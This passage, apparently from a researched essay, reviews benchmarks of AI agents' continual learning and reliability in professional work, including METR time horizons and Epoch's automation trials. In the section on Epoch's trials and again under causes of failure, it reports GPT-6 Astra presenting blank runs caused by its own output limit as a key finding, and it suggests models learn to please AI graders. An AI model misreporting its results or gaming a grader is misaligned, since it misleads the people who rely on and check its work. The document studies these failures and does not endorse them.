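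The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, keeping the models' weights fixed. Each combination worked through all 120 tasks in the same order and could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. In one trial, an agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more.

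Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code did best. With the second submission it passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks, or 23.3%. The 47.7% counts every level the agent never reached as a failure, so it understates how often the agent succeeded at work it attempted:

| Level | Tasks attempted | Tasks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
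| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 378 | 286 | 76% |

A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass 56% of 19-item levels and 32% of 37-item ones. Its pass rate would therefore fall at higher levels even if the quality of its work stayed the same.

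An AI agent marks the work, and it agreed with human markers on 96.9% of items in a sample. But one item wrongly marked as failed is enough to end a ladder. If marking errors were spread evenly, more than half of all levels would contain at least one error, so some good work has probably been marked as failed.

The exam doesn't include a run in which the agents lose their notes between tasks. Its designers acknowledge that they would need one to measure what the retained knowledge contributes. The headline figure therefore measures how far an agent with memory can get through connected professional work to a strict standard, but not how much of that success came from experience, because an agent that learned nothing might have done nearly as well.

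The effect of feedback is also hard to interpret, because a second attempt helps even without feedback. The second submission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and by 13.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent that passes a level half the time by luck would pass it 75% of the time with two attempts. A few extra passes early in a ladder also give the agent more levels to try.

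Rising pass rates don't show learning either. Across the 17 systems, the median chance of passing the next level rose from 55% after level 1 to 80% after level 4. Agents may have been using what they had learned, but the rate could also have risen because only the tasks that suited them were left by then.

The harness made a large difference. The researchers tested six models with both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that work with many models. With a second submission, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Newer models were not always better. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7% of levels, while its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 30.7%.

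### Skills, lessons and hints

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *ContinualSkillBench*. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) so that an agent could reuse skills from earlier tasks in later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise reusable skills.

Keeping experience raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field. To find out whether the skills were responsible, the researchers also tested two models in three of the fields with agents that kept the history and feedback but couldn't write skills. The average scores were 0.469 for agents that started afresh each time, 0.585 for those that kept only the history and feedback, and 0.582 for those that also wrote skills. Nearly all the benefit came from the history, which agrees with the results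 of Continual Learning Bench.

The averages don't show how results differed by kind of work. Skills usually helped when a task had one exact answer, while history alone usually did better on open-ended tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that a written skill keeps a procedure stable but can limit the agent to solutions that worked before. Hatano and Inagaki described the same weakness in routine experts.

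Some of the improvement may be shallow. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%, with or without skills. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75% on the same questions with no experience. GPT-5.3-Codex probably didn't learn that much medicine from a few dozen cases, and may have learned what form of answer the marking program expected. People starting a job also have to learn how their employer wants things done, but that is a small part of a doctor's experience.

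Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, found that experience lowered agents' scores. Their test, Trainee-Bench, gives an agent the role of a company intern who has to attend meetings, audit transactions and ask colleagues for missing information. To test learning, they had the agent work for a simulated day, receive feedback on what it had missed and write down lessons. On the second day it did the same types of task with different details.

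GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 on the first day to 0.36 on the second, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.36 to 0.33. Both models did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. The researchers found that agents often failed at a different point on the second day, so the lessons from the first day didn't apply. On easy tasks the agents had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons they wrote could mislead them.

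This is weak evidence that experience does harm. Nobody tested the models on the second day's tasks without the lessons, so those tasks may have been harder, and both models were old by 2026. In a further experiment, hints from people about how to approach a set of hard tasks raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas several rounds of learning from its own attempts added only 0.04. The model could follow a good strategy but seldom found one. A company could get much better work from such a model by having its staff write down what they know, but the model would be using the staff's experience rather than gaining its own.

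### Whether newer models learn more from memory

These results may already be out of date. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original 12 systems, with slightly different averages. One of them used Claude Opus 4.7, which did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The Continual Learning Exam tested newer models, but not Astra or any version of Claude Fable.

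The main evidence about newer models comes from a developer, Anthropic, which had Claude Fable 5 play the deck-building card game Slay the Spire and let it keep notes in files. The notes improved its performance three times as much as they did for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The AI company Vellum reports that Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times as often.

Anthropic's comparison comes close to measuring gain, because it looks at how much memory adds to each model. It suggests that better models write more useful notes or make better use of them. Guan and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o built up more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. However, Anthropic's threefold difference could mean gains of 30 points and 10, or of three points and one. Anthropic's result also comes from a single game with fixed rules, which a model can replay any number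 of times. And the pattern doesn't always hold. In Guan and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best scores without experience but gained less from experience than either of the other models.

### The missing comparison with people

Learn2Play Bench compared agents with students who played the same games, but the studies of professional work report no such comparison. Experts reviewed the tasks in Continual Learning Bench for realism, but the researchers report no human scores. Snorkel AI is now working on human results for some of the tasks. The professionals who wrote the Continual Learning Exam didn't take it, and people in Trainee-Bench only gave hints.

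Without such results, nobody can conclude that agents learn less from a series of jobs than a new employee would. A normalised gain of 25% means a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, and perhaps nobody could get a perfect score. In the database task, that would require answering every question correctly without running any queries, even the first question about an unfamiliar database. An engineer who answered 90% of the questions correctly and used five queries per question would score 0.9 × (1 − 5/15) = 0.6, not far above Claude Code's 0.551. Real engineers might score much higher, or they might score lower.

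The same gap affects the tasks that no system learned. Experts judged that an analyst could find a pattern in the survival studies, but none of the experts had to find it. A competent accountant might fail many levels of the Continual Learning Exam by missing one item in 27.

Longer tests could also change which methods look best. The series in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 jobs, while Asawa notes that people continue for hundreds or thousands. A complete history becomes more expensive and harder to use as it grows, so keeping one, the method that did best in these tests, may be among the first to fail over a career. None of the four benchmarks has yet tested an agent whose weights changed between jobs, the kind of learning Sutton and Patel consider necessary.

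## Whether the gap makes AI unreliable in professional work

An employer may care less about how an agent learns than about whether anyone can trust its work. An agent that drafted its next contract properly would be useful even if it had learned nothing from the last 20, and learning a lot would not rule out a disastrous mistake.

Reliability, meaning how consistently a system meets the required standard, has four parts:

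- average quality, or how good the work usually is
- consistency, or whether the agent does equally well when it repeats the same job
- behaviour in rare cases, including how much damage the agent does when it fails
- recognition of its own limits, so that it asks for help when a job is beyond it

An average score measures the quality of an agent's work but not how predictable its errors are. Suppose two agents each review 90% of a law firm's contracts correctly. One fails on every contract under Scottish law and on nothing else, so the firm can send those contracts to a lawyer. The other fails without any pattern, so a lawyer has to read every contract.

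### What repeated attempts show

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked each model afterwards how confident it was.

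To measure consistency, they took the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, *p*, and calculated:

**consistency = (2*p* − 1)²**

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the formula measures how predictable the result is, not how good it is.

Consistency was low in all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its attempts vary more. Most models coped well when a tool failed. Many did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request, whereas a good employee would treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same instruction.

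Recent models are better calibrated, which means that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on the general tasks, their confidence has become no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. An agent that gave 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeded on 80 would be perfectly calibrated, but its user would still not know which 20 to check.

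Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small improvements in reliability. That conclusion depends partly on how they calculated their overall score. Only a ninth of the score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. Another ninth measures whether it takes similar steps, and another whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money. A client with a correct tax return doesn't mind if the accountant did the calculations in a different order. The researchers also left harmful mistakes out of the overall score, so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made far fewer of those mistakes. Those two models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 a few months before GPT-6 Astra almost completed it.

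A more recent figure comes from AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's public health insurance programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

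Very different agents could produce that figure. An agent that had a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get about 62% of them right five times in a row. Its user could ask each question five times and take the most common answer, which would be right more than 99% of the time. Another agent might always be right on 62.5% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so asking it again would not help.

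GPT-5, an older model, was in between. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### How errors compound

Professional work usually takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

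**chance of success = *p*ⁿ**

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To complete 90% of such jobs, it would need to get 99.9% of the steps right.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it checks each step and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of the jobs instead of 37%. If it repairs only half, it completes about 61%.

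The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. An agent might make no mistakes on nine jobs in ten and get 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It would get 99% of all steps right and complete about 90% of the jobs.

A wrong assumption at the start is harder to repair, because later checks may rely on it too. An agent that mistakes prices in cents for prices in dollars could do all its later calculations correctly, check them and find nothing wrong.

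### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizons measure how success declines as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks, runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

These horizons have grown quickly, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models fail fewer tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for some recent models by up to 20%.

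In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results using much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

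Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a graph of such successes shows nothing about reliability. Raising the bar from 50% to 80% cut Claude Mythos Preview's horizon from about 16 hours to four, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 13 hours and a 99% horizon of roughly 35 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates. If they double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours in just under two years. Marcus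 is right that the 50% horizon is little guide to dependable work today, but if the trend continued, models would be able to do long tasks dependably fairly soon.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

Records from inside AI companies are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

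Ramez Naam used such records to work out the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's testers two hours and 40 minutes. That would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold, which would still matter to anyone who plans work around the projections.

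### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his work, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* describes a larger attempt that October. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models regular Epoch tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

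Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

The models tended to meet the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. They could suggest promising directions for research, for instance, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart.

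In the most revealing failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own limit had caused them. This mistake would have made its conclusion wrong even if every later step in the analysis had been correct.

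No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. An employee's first draft might not score 100% either, since colleagues often send work back.

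METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What causes the failures

Lack of experience is only one possible cause of unreliable work. The model may not have had the information it needed, or the request may have been unclear. Its training may have rewarded the wrong things, or it may not be capable enough yet. Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the model lacked information, better documents should fix the problem, and if the request was unclear, rewording it should. If the model was not capable enough, a more capable one should do better with the same documents and request. If the model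 lacks experience, it should improve after it has done similar work and seen the results.

Missing context probably explains many failures in large organisations. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test by the research company SemiAnalysis. In one GDPx task, a model works on a mock takeover of a snack company and has to find the facts in about 2,000 files, whereas an older test, OpenAI's GDPval, put all the necessary details in the request. The best model completed only 12% of GDPx tasks across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also long, with a default limit of eight hours, so the search for information can't be the only cause of the low scores.

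OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work also suggest that context matters. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code is easier to check automatically than most office work, so the low rate probably isn't due to a lack of practice at uncheckable tasks. The agents' unfamiliarity with internal systems may be a better explanation.

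Context doesn't explain the pilot experiment, however. Astra had chosen the text limit itself, and the blank answers were in its own results.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to create a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, a 15-week course with tests. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes but noticed none of them itself. Mollick wonders whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own failure to specify what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI.

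Professionals are supposed to cope with vague requests, though a clearer one would have helped here. An experienced teacher would probably have realised that somebody who asks for something fun doesn't want tests. Vague requests also seem to explain little of the gap at OpenAI, since Naam's conclusions barely changed when he raised the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

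Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on work that a program can check, and on Epoch's tasks the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thinks solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. It also seems to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. His evidence is mostly his own impressions and those of other users, and Epoch's pilot experiment used an earlier version of Astra. Still, a model that had learned to please a grader might well present 22% of failed runs as a discovery, because a report with a striking finding looks better than one that admits a faulty set-up.

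Some failures come from a lack of capability, and better models have removed some of these without any experience of the job. Epoch automated its charting task because models improved, though none had spent months in its office. The success rate of OpenAI's models on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. Anyone who thinks only practice on the job can produce professional judgement has to explain these gains.

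Inexperience is still a plausible cause of the mistake in the pilot experiment. A researcher who has seen an exciting result turn out to come from a faulty setting learns to suspect the set-up first. A written rule to count the blank answers would have caught this mistake, but experience is most useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to write a rule about. To blame inexperience with any confidence, researchers would have to show that feedback on earlier experiments prevents such mistakes, including new kinds, and that better documents and training do not. Poor training for judgement explains the current evidence at least as well.

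### Human error and the safeguards around it

People are unreliable too. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that experts often judge the same case differently on different days. Experts also disagree about what counts as good work. According to Under30CEO, human experts agreed with one another on only 71% of a selected part of GDPval. Some work that one manager rejects would satisfy another, whether a person or an AI produced it.

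Professions guard against mistakes by having people check one another. Suppose a doctor writes one dangerous prescription in every 1,000 and a pharmacist catches 90% of them. Patients then receive only one dangerous prescription for every 10,000 written. This works because doctors and pharmacists tend to make different mistakes. If an AI agent wrote the prescriptions and a second copy of the same model checked them, the copy might miss half of the dangerous ones because it makes the same mistakes. If it caught 90% of the rest, 55% of the dangerous prescriptions would get through, instead of 10%.

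Aviation requires far more reliability than most professions. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Tests of agents are much too small to detect rare disasters. Five attempts at each of 191 tasks give 955 attempts per model, so a mistake that happens once in 10,000 attempts would have only a 9% chance of appearing. Waymo could measure its rate of serious crashes only because its cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

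For now, most agents work with a person who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They think human review helps explain why programmers adopted AI coding tools so widely before the tools were reliable.

This review takes time. OpenAI's agents sometimes hand over work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian report on the company's September figures, adds that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

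Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take a person three hours, and the person has to do the whole task if the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes an hour, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.6 hours, which saves a little time. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, and doing the task without the agent would be quicker.

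If an agent could tell when it had failed, the person would only need to check the doubtful work. Human experts are not very good at recognizing their own failures either, but a new employee who is unsure can ask a colleague. More than a fifth of Astra's runs came back empty, which was a strong hint that something was wrong, but it didn't ask anyone.
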